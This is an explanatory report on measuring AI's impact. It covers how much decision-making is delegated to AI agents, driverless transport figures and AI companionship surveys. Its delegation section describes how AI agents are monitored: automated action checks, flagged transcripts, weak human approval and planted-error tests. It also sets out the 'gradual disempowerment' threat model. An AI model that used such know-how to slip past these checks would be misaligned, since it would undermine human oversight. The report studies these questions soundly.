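A delegated decision is a choice that takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Decisions are harder to count than work because they differ so much in importance. If a drug company has AI draft a thousand paragraphs of a safety report, staff can easily rewrite or delete any of them, so the drafts don't commit the company to anything. But the single decision to approve the drug for sale exposes patients to it.

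The count of decisions also depends on how finely someone divides an activity. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own agents in August 2026. Most were presumably small steps, such as opening a file, but each would count as much as a decision to release a new model.

### From information to action

Delegation usually happens in steps. A bank that handles loan applications might go through four of them:

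1. Information: AI summarises each applicant's finances, and a loan officer decides.
2. Recommendation: AI proposes an answer, and the officer considers it alongside other evidence.
3. Default: AI's answer takes effect unless an officer objects, or after an approval that officers hardly ever withhold.
4. Action without case-by-case review: AI accepts or refuses the applicant, while people write the rules and perhaps check a sample afterwards.

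The bank can go from weighing the AI's recommendations to accepting them by default without anyone choosing to make that change. An officer who studies every recommendation in January may be signing two hundred a day by December, even though the form and the official procedure haven't changed.

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so courts have had to determine which decisions qualify. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a recommendation with enough influence counts as a decision even if someone else formally makes the final one.

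### Calculating a delegated share

The delegated share is the proportion of delegated decisions in a stated set. If decision $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $d_i$ is 1 for a delegated decision and 0 for any other, then

$$\text{delegated share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. AI decides 950 of them, each for $10,000, and approves 800. Loan officers decide the other 50, each for $300,000, and approve 40. AI has then approved $8 million in loans, and the officers have approved $12 million.

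| Weight | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Every application counts equally | 95% |
| Money lent | 40% |
| Money requested | 39% |
| Only applications on which competent lenders might disagree | 50% |

The last row assumes that any lender would decide 900 of AI's cases the same way, while lenders could disagree about all 50 of the officers' cases. Weighting by money lent leaves out the 150 people whom AI refused, although a refusal may matter more to the applicant than an approval does to the bank.

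None of these weights captures the decision about the minimum score an applicant needs. If the bank's managers raise that score, their single decision may change hundreds of outcomes. A bank that delegates 95% of applications to AI can therefore still control its lending policy, but it gives up much more control if AI also sets the minimum score. A useful indicator would report decisions about rules separately from decisions about cases.

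### Logs of AI agents

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it is measuring. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring the share of decisions delegated to AI. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

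Combining these figures into one share requires a weight for each type of decision. If a session contained equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, Claude would make 55% of them. With four execution decisions for every planning decision, Claude would make 70%, even though people still mostly chose the goal. The study also excludes sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial part of Claude Code's activity and probably involve more delegation.

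Another approach is to time how long an agent works without stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code's turns, which end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length is a poor proxy for delegation, though, because a faster model can make the same decisions in less time.

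Approval settings are more informative. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the logs don't show whether users would notice a harmful action in time.

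This series has also become harder to continue because in August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code customers. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones without asking the user. A later rise in sessions without manual approval might therefore reflect the new default rather than growing trust, much as the Census Bureau's adoption rate rose when the bureau changed its question.

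Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people were involved in irreversible actions as often as in others, about 0.2% of all actions would be irreversible and have no person involved. The true share could be much lower or higher, and it matters more than either of the two separate percentages. Claude made these classifications too, and it couldn't see whether a customer reviewed the results later or whether an apparent financial trade was only a simulation.

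### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work.

The rating scale comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works autonomously. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

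The 26% is therefore a share of work, and people are still supposed to approve the results. Anthropic reports no measured area at level 5. The speed of the rise also partly reflects the cut-off at level 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and if many tasks were already close to level 4, a modest improvement could have moved many of them past it at once.

The company's monitoring figures may reveal more about delegation. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. People saw about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts through this channel, so AI was doing most of the checking as well as much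 of the work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to employees', which could make these numbers easier to trust.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes two more direct measures of delegation in research. One is to survey staff about AI's part in each high-stakes decision a company makes, such as setting research priorities, starting a training run or releasing a model. The other is to have companies list the actions that AI may take without human approval. This list could serve as an early indicator because it records the authority given to AI before anyone can see the effects.

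### Trading, credit, hiring and purchases

Traders delegated decisions to computers long before language models existed. High-frequency trading firms, whose systems place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, have by most estimates accounted for roughly half of US stock trading for more than a decade. These systems mostly follow narrow strategies within limits that people set. Still, their use shows that this much of the trading in one large market can be delegated while the economy otherwise remains ordinary.

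In consumer credit, the American company Upstart reports that about nine in ten of its loans are processed without human involvement by Upstart. The company sells its lending model to banks, so it benefits from a high number. The figure also covers only completed loans, which leaves out applicants the model refused.

Hiring is harder to measure because employers can describe the same software as an adviser or a decision-maker. Since 2023 New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools that replace a person's judgment or substantially assist it, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Lucas Wright and other researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. This doesn't show whether the other 373 used such tools or broke the law.

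Counts of purchases by AI agents can overstate how much shoppers delegate. A shopper may buy a product that a chatbot recommended, approve a basket that an agent filled, or let an agent choose and buy products up to a spending limit. Only the last is fully delegated, but companies that sell shopping software often report all sales that AI "influenced". An official statistic would need to record who chose the product and who authorised the payment.

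*The Agentic Economy* concludes that comparable data from firms on delegated tasks and human overrides don't yet exist worldwide. There is no credible figure for the share of an economy's decisions that AI makes.

### Public registers

Some governments, including those of Britain and the Netherlands, publish registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. These registers help people learn that a system exists, but they usually list systems rather than decisions, so a chatbot that answers questions about parking and a program that settles millions of tax returns may each have one entry. A register can also grow because officials have become better at reporting.

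The European Union's database of content moderation decisions is better suited to an indicator. Online platforms, apart from the smallest, must submit a record each time they remove or restrict a user's content and state whether they did so by fully automated means. Researchers can therefore calculate the share of these removals and restrictions that was fully automated. But the platforms classify their own decisions, and the database omits decisions to leave content up, which are far more numerous. A register of benefit or immigration decisions could use the same design if it also recorded the outcome, any appeal, and whether a person changed the result.

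### When a person's approval means little

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Staff officially made the decision and could change the software's result, but they changed it in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern among programmers, who approved 97% of individual permission requests. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. People evidently supervise more actively when they have opinions on the question and aren't interrupted dozens of times a day.

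A low overruling rate doesn't prove that supervision has failed, because the system might usually be right. If reviewers never reject a good answer,

$$\text{overruling rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors that reviewers catch}$$

If reviewers correct 3% of an AI system's answers, it could be that 4% of the answers are wrong and the reviewers catch three quarters of the errors. It could also be that 20% are wrong and the reviewers catch 15% of the errors. Only someone who knows which answers were wrong can distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones.

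One way to test whether people review what they approve is to plant errors. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to promote automated checking, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions is a good reason to doubt that every approval in a long series reflects a human decision.

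Human approval of an AI system's decisions can become a formality for several reasons. An official with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may see only the facts that the system selected, and may have to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing. To judge whether people are really deciding, an auditor would want to know how long reviewers spend on each case, what other information they have, and how many planted errors they catch. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the number of defects in AI's output under different levels of supervision. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can grow even if people supervise as much as before, because AI may make more decisions or more consequential ones.

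Companies also face commercial pressure to check AI output less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. Any firm in that position can hire reviewers, slow down, or let more code through without a person reading it.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many choices to delegate decisions to AI could together deprive humanity of control, without an AI rebellion or any single handover. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that relies on workers' taxes and soldiers' cooperation has a reason to keep its citizens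 educated and reasonably content, even if it doesn't care about them.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less. Each firm or ministry might have good reasons to delegate decisions to AI, since those that insist on human approval would be slower and costlier than their competitors. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit lobbying against rules protecting them.

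Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Conventional statistics could look excellent during relative disempowerment. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. If GDP grew fivefold while that share fell to 20%, consumers would still spend about 43% more than before, but most production would no longer respond to what they wanted.

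Labour's share of income and consumers' share of spending are therefore natural indicators for this argument. Other possible indicators are the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work, the share of investment and hiring decisions that companies delegate, and how often elections or court rulings change what automated systems do. These indicators would need to move together to support the argument, because an ageing population, for instance, can reduce tax revenue from work without any loss of human control.

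A common objection to such scenarios is that they assume too much about how AI will develop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that they all assume technology will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment or a serious accident might instead provoke strikes, new laws or a collapse in investment. Kulveit and colleagues answer the general objection that people would notice and resist by arguing that the institutions people would use to resist would be weakening at the same time. This is possible but has not been demonstrated, and it depends on how early the resistance begins.

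Others would object that delegation can give people more power. Someone with a capable AI adviser could challenge a benefit decision she once would have had to accept, and shareholders and voters would keep their legal powers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it is enough for each AI system to obey its user, because competition could still push users towards choices that are bad for everyone. Their claim about governments is also debatable. Some states that live on oil revenue do neglect their citizens' rights, but Norway, which already had strong institutions, remained a democracy after it found oil. This suggests that what a country does before its government stops depending on workers could matter a great deal.

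### Possible thresholds

There is no accepted level of delegation at which AI becomes transformative. The trading example shows why a percentage alone would be a poor threshold. A threshold would be more meaningful if it also accounted for the stakes of the decisions, whether people can reverse them, and whether people can take back the authority to make them.

Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making, adopted in 2019, ranks decisions by both stakes and reversibility. Its four impact levels range from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. An indicator could track how many decisions at those levels AI makes without meaningful review. It would have to use evidence such as whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors, because official records could show zero such decisions even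 if people sign off without checking.

Reversing a decision is different from recovering the power to make it. In 2012 a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm could switch the program off, but it couldn't undo most of the trades. A bank would have the opposite problem if it could correct any individual loan but had dismissed nearly everyone who knew how to assess one. If it received 1,000 applications a month and had kept two officers who could each decide 50, they could handle only 10% of the applications during a system failure.

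Regulators could measure an organisation's capacity to make decisions without AI by running drills in which it works without its AI for a week. They would record how many decisions people completed and how good those decisions were. In lending, a demanding threshold might require that AI decides more than half of lending by value without meaningful review, and that lenders would need more than a year to restore human decision-making. Both figures are arbitrary, but the second condition would identify delegation that is hard to reverse. A single market, such as high-speed trading, might meet both conditions, so a claim about the whole economy would need similar results in several essential areas, such as credit, hiring, health care and public benefits. In other activities, such as driving, the delegated decisions are too fast and numerous to list individually.

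## Driverless transport

Driverless trips and miles are much easier to count than the decisions behind them. Operators charge for each trip, the cars log every mile, and some regulators, including the California Public Utilities Commission, require regular reports. An observer can also check fairly easily whether anyone is in the driver's seat, whereas a reader often can't tell whether AI wrote a document.

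### What counts as driverless

The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many privately owned cars offer this driver assistance, including Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). At Level 4 the car doesn't need a person ready to take over, though it may work only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 4 car can still carry a safety driver during tests, so a count of driverless trips has to exclude those trips.

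By July 2026, customers of Tesla's robotaxi service had travelled 2.5 million miles, but only 380,000 of those miles, or 15%, were in cars without a safety monitor on board, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether this total included supervised driving.

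Remote assistance complicates the claim that no human is driving. When a driverless car can't interpret a situation, such as confusing roadworks, it can request help from staff at a distant centre. They typically answer a question or suggest a path while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. If they steered the car remotely, a human would still be driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. If each took five minutes of staff time, the total would be about 13,500 hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the cars would have driven for about 1.7 million hours, so staff would have spent less than 1% of that time helping them.

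Even a small amount of remote help can be essential to driverless cars. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to a loss of contact with the company's cloud computers and reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope by themselves when communication or remote assistance fails.

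### The largest fleets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reports that Waymo provided over 500,000 paid rides a week in October 2026. In September, about 357,000 of its weekly rides were in California, so most of the 15 metropolitan areas it serves contribute few rides. In February, when it served six areas, it already provided more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The number of areas has more than doubled since then, but weekly rides have risen by only about a quarter.

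| Operator | Activity | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 500,000 paid rides a week (October 2026); 271.3 million driverless miles in total (to June 2026) | 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Apollo Go | 3.2 million driverless rides (first quarter of 2026); 34 million autonomous km, or 21 million miles (third quarter) | 30 cities, including some with only tests |
| Tesla | 3.1 million driverless miles (22 January to 18 October 2026) | Six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida |

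Waymo's total mileage is the company's own figure. The Apollo Go ride count, from Baidu (2026), averages about 246,000 a week but predates the Wuhan stoppage. The distance and the number of cities come from Baidu's third-quarter results (Baidu, 2026). The distance is measured in autonomous kilometres, which may include driving with a safety operator. In August, Baidu (2026) reported that over 240 million of its 350 million autonomous kilometres, or roughly two thirds, were fully driverless. The Tesla mileage comes from the company's safety page, as reported in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. It excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars must carry a safety driver.

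Smaller operators include Amazon's Zoox in the United States, and Pony AI and WeRide in China.

### One fleet and three denominators

Waymo's market share can be large or negligible, depending on the total it is measured against. The data company YipitData estimated that Waymo took about 27% of ride-hailing bookings by value within its San Francisco service area in spring 2025, more than Lyft. Its share of trips was probably a little smaller because its fares tended to be higher, but the service has grown since.

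There is no official count of American ride-hailing trips. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, some of them in Canada, and had between a quarter and a third of the market. That implies roughly 2.5 to 3.3 billion trips a year. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week come to 26 million a year, or 0.8% to 1% of the total.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts Waymo's total at just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March. Waymo drove about 50 million more in the next three months. By comparison, Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year.

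| Denominator | Waymo's share |
|---|---|
| Ride-hailing bookings in its San Francisco service area, spring 2025 | About 27% |
| US ride-hailing trips, October 2026 | About 0.9% |
| US vehicle miles, second quarter of 2026 | About 0.006% |

The last figure is one mile in 16,000, and many of those miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Total miles rose by 18% between the two quarters, while rides fell by 3%. An indicator based on all vehicle miles would have shown rapid growth even though rides fell, so the indicator should count only miles with passengers or freight.

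Ride-hailing is a small part of road travel. Waymo's cars drove about eight miles in California for every ride they gave, including miles without a passenger. If driverless cars provided all 3 billion American ride-hailing trips at that ratio, they would account for about 0.7% of vehicle miles. A driverless service could therefore replace nearly every ride-hailing driver without much effect on how most people travel.

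### Forecasts and results

Forecasts of self-driving cars have a poor record, and the following three all missed their dates. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

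Musk was wrong again in 2025, when he said Tesla's service would be available to half the American population by the end of that year. A year after he said it, The Standard found that the service had reached only a handful of cities besides Austin, often just in outlying districts. Tesla had also planned to enter seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026 but launched in only three of them.

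Sceptics were also wrong to think the technology would never leave the test track. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver in February 2023, and its total has since grown more than 270-fold. But extrapolating from real growth can also fail. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they would reach a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. The actual figure was a little over 400,000. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course for a million a week by the end of 2026. It still had that target in late October, when meeting it would have required doubling weekly rides in about two months.

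Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP panel's median expert expects that by 2030 "autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of U.S. ride-hailing trips". To settle this forecast, someone has to decide whether a car with a safety monitor counts as autonomous and whether the share refers to all of 2030 or only its final months. They also need a count of all ride-hailing trips, including those booked through Waymo's own app rather than Uber or Lyft.

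If the market stays at 3 billion trips a year, a 20% share is about 11.5 million trips a week, or 23 times Waymo's current number. To reach that by mid-2030, driverless rides would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year. Waymo's annual trips tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would pass 20% in 2029. But its weekly rides grew by only about 25% between February and October 2026. At that slower pace, it would have about 3% of the market in mid-2030, although Tesla and others would add to the driverless total. The panel's forecast for driverless rides therefore requires a return to the growth of 2025, whereas its forecast for work hours assisted by AI requires growth slightly below the recent rate.

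### Freight

Far more people drive freight for a living than the attention to robotaxis suggests. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks, and many others deliver parcels. Driverless cars may already be affecting ride-hailing drivers. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. A similar effect in trucking would reach many more full-time workers.

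Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage than robotaxis. The American company Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one, though the software still did the driving. By October 2025 it had reported 100,000 driverless miles, compared with the roughly 190 billion miles that American tractor-trailers cover each year.

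The unit of measurement matters in freight too. A driverless truck might do the 280 motorway miles of a 300-mile haul, with people driving the ten miles at each end. Software would drive 93% of the miles but complete no trip on its own. Drivers also secure loads, inspect the vehicle and deal with customers, so the mileage share would overstate how much of their job had been automated. Even so, freight is a more promising indicator of economic change than ride-hailing. If driverless trucks took over 13% of tractor-trailer miles, they would drive about as many miles as a fleet providing every ride-hailing trip in the country.

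### Why the figures lag behind the technology

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. Six years later, it provides about 1% of American ride-hailing trips. By Waymo's own account, bad driving is not the reason for this small share. The company calculates that its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same conditions.

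The price of the cars seems to be only part of the explanation. If a robotaxi costs $100,000, lasts five years and gives 20 rides a day, the vehicle costs about $2.70 a ride, much less than a human driver would. Providing 20% of American ride-hailing would take about 82,000 such cars, which would cost $8.2 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. At ten rides a day, however, the cost per ride and the number of cars needed both double, and operators also have to pay for depots, cleaning, charging, remote staff and empty driving. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

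A lack of permits can stop an operator from growing even when it has the money. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences, which prevented companies from adding cars or entering new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze also affected competitors whose cars had kept running. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China lifted the freeze in July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outer districts with simpler roads, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

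Operators also expand cautiously into difficult conditions. Tesla recorded only 113,000 of its 3.1 million driverless miles in rain, though this may partly reflect the local climate. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla's cars keep mostly to slower roads in limited zones. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August fell about 9% below their June level.

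The slow replacement of old vehicles would delay the spread of driverless private cars. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy around 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle were driverless, replacing half the fleet would take about nine years, although driverless cars would account for half of all miles driven sooner because people drive new cars more. Software updates can't always shorten this delay. Tesla, for example, has told owners of cars with an older computer that their hardware cannot support unsupervised driving.

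Driverless mileage may therefore trail what AI can do by ten years or more. It also measures only one kind of AI. A language model could take over much of a law firm's work while driverless cars remained unsafe in snow, so low mileage is weak evidence about AI in offices.

### Horses and motor vehicles

The shift from horses to cars gives some idea of how large a share of transport driverless vehicles would need to be transformative. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 8 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1930. Traffic counts in New York showed more motor vehicles than horses by 1912, but the country's population of horses and mules peaked only around 1915, at about 26 million, and was still about 3 million in 1960. A New Yorker and an Iowa farmer could have disagreed for decades about whether cars had replaced horses, much as a San Franciscan and someone in rural Ohio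 might now disagree about whether driverless cars have transformed transport.

By this standard, LEAP's threshold of 20% of ride-hailing would be too low, since it would amount to only about 0.15% of American vehicle miles. Dubai has a more ambitious target, which Baidu and Uber give as 25% of all transport trips by 2030. But the city's metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2009, so what the target means depends on whether trains count.

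Half of a country's road miles, excluding empty ones, would be a more defensible threshold. Even with empty miles included, Waymo's American mileage would have to grow about 8,000-fold, or double 13 times, to reach half of the total. The number of registered cars doubled between 11 and 12 times from 1900 to 1930. Driverless mileage would reach half around 2039 if it doubled every year, or shortly before 2060 if it doubled every two and a half years, as car registrations did on average over those three decades.

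Driverless cars could still change less than the first cars did, because they are no faster than ordinary ones. The first cars let people live farther from work and make many trips they had never made by horse. Driverless cars might similarly let children and blind people travel alone, or lead commuters to move farther away because they can sleep on the journey. The share of existing trips made by driverless cars would not capture these changes, so it would be useful to measure the total number and length of trips as well.

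The change also became hard to undo, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider essential to a transformation. By the 1930s a city could not easily have returned to horses, because most of its stables, farriers and hay dealers were gone. The corresponding sign for driverless transport would be a generation in which few people had learned to drive.

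## Companionship and relationships with AI

AI could change people's private lives a great deal without much effect on economic statistics. If a widow who used to phone her sister every evening talks to a free chatbot instead, GDP stays the same because it omits most of the value of free services. But confidants influence whom people marry, how they raise children and how they cope with illness, so replacing confidants with AI could affect more of life than replacing drivers would.

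Published figures for AI companionship range from 3% to 72%, largely because surveys use the word for at least four things:

- having ever used a companion app, such as Replika or Character.ai, which offers conversation with an artificial character
- asking a chatbot for emotional support or advice
- using AI for companionship every day
- regarding an AI as a friend or romantic partner

A teenager who tried Character.ai once as a joke has only used a companion app. A man who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to his wife has only sought personal advice from a chatbot, perhaps to improve a human relationship.

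### The forecast for 2030

The LEAP panel forecast what proportion of American adults "will self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040.

The panellists saw a baseline of 6%, from a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the same poll, 16% said they had ever used AI for companionship. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as companionship. Getting from 6% to 15% by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 18% a year, and doubling that to 30% by 2040 would require about 7% a year.

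The rules for settling the forecast are broader than the baseline because they accept polls that ask about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, 4% said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. A question that combined the two would have produced a figure between 10% and 14%. Part of the rise from 6% to 15% could therefore come from a change in wording, as happened with the Census Bureau's adoption rate.

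The baseline is also doubtful. Pew's 4% for people who *ever* use chatbots for companionship is lower than AP-NORC's 6% for people who use AI that way every day, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap in surveys of this size. Pew's figure may be lower because some people chose emotional support, which Pew listed separately, instead of companionship. Pew also asked what people do now, which leaves out those who tried it once and stopped.

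Only 24% of adults in the Pew survey used chatbots daily for any purpose. If that share didn't change, more than 60% of daily users would have to use AI for companionship every day for such use to reach 15% of adults. If half of adults used chatbots daily by 2030, 30% of daily users would be enough.

### What other surveys found

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of survey respondents had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The research paper on the same survey, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), reports that most people used general systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used AI designed for companionship.

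The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classes 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users. It asked about seven uses of AI, including romantic chat and seeking company when lonely, but also entertainment and relationship advice.

Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults have ever used one. That is hard to reconcile with the 3% in Pew's survey who use Character.ai, even allowing for other apps and people who have stopped. Many of Verasight's respondents were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots.

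Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, according to a presentation by its researcher Michael Robb. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

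| Survey | What it asked about | Population | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Ever used AI companions | Americans aged 13–17 | April–May 2025 | 72% |
| AP-NORC | Using AI for companionship | US adults | July 2025 | 16% ever, 6% daily |
| AI Security Institute | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | UK adults | Published 2025 | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
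| Pew Research Center | Ever use chatbots for companionship; for emotional support or advice | US adults | February 2026 | 4%; 10% |
| Verasight | Ever used AI companion apps | US adults | May 2026 | 35%, including 8% who use them frequently |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Seven social, emotional or recreational uses | US adults who use the internet | May 2026 | 27% |
| Gallup | Ever used AI as a companion or friend | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | May–August 2026 | 33% (median country) |

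The Gallup figure is less precise than a sample of nearly 16,000 suggests. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that the respondents in 14 of the 16 countries were not a random sample.

Far fewer people report closer relationships with AI. Among the Elon centre's companion users, 31% consider the chatbot a friend and 11% would rather talk to it than to friends or family, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That is about 8% and 3% of adults who use the internet. Among the American teenagers, 9% used AI as a friend or best friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious conversation, The Post Millennial reports. A third of the teenagers had discussed something serious with an AI instead of a person, but they may have done so only once, so the headline of The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) overstates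 the result.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites another survey, in which the Center for Democracy and Technology found that about one in five American high school students said "they or someone they knew" had had a romantic relationship with AI. Such relationships could still be rare, because several students can answer yes on account of the same one. If 1% of students had had one, and each student would know if any of 20 others had, about 19% would truthfully answer yes.

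### Why company logs give smaller figures

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that just under 3% of conversations with Claude had an emotional purpose, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% as games or role play.

These figures don't contradict the surveys, because they count conversations or messages, while surveys count people. In mid-2025 about 700 million people a week sent ChatGPT roughly 18 billion messages, or 26 each. If 1.9% of those concerned personal matters, the average was about half a message per user per week. The number of people involved depends on how many such messages each of them sent:

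| Personal messages sent by each person who discusses such matters | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| 2 a week | 24% |
| 1 a day | 7% |
| 10 a day | 0.7% |

The logs are therefore consistent with a quarter of users occasionally asking for support, but much less consistent with a large share having long personal conversations every day, at least on ChatGPT in 2025.

Counts based on ChatGPT logs could still miss some companionship. If someone tells ChatGPT about a football match every evening, as they might tell a husband, the conversation would probably be classified as sport. The logs also exclude companion apps, and Murphy and colleagues cite a report that Character.ai alone had 20 million monthly users.

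### Effects on loneliness

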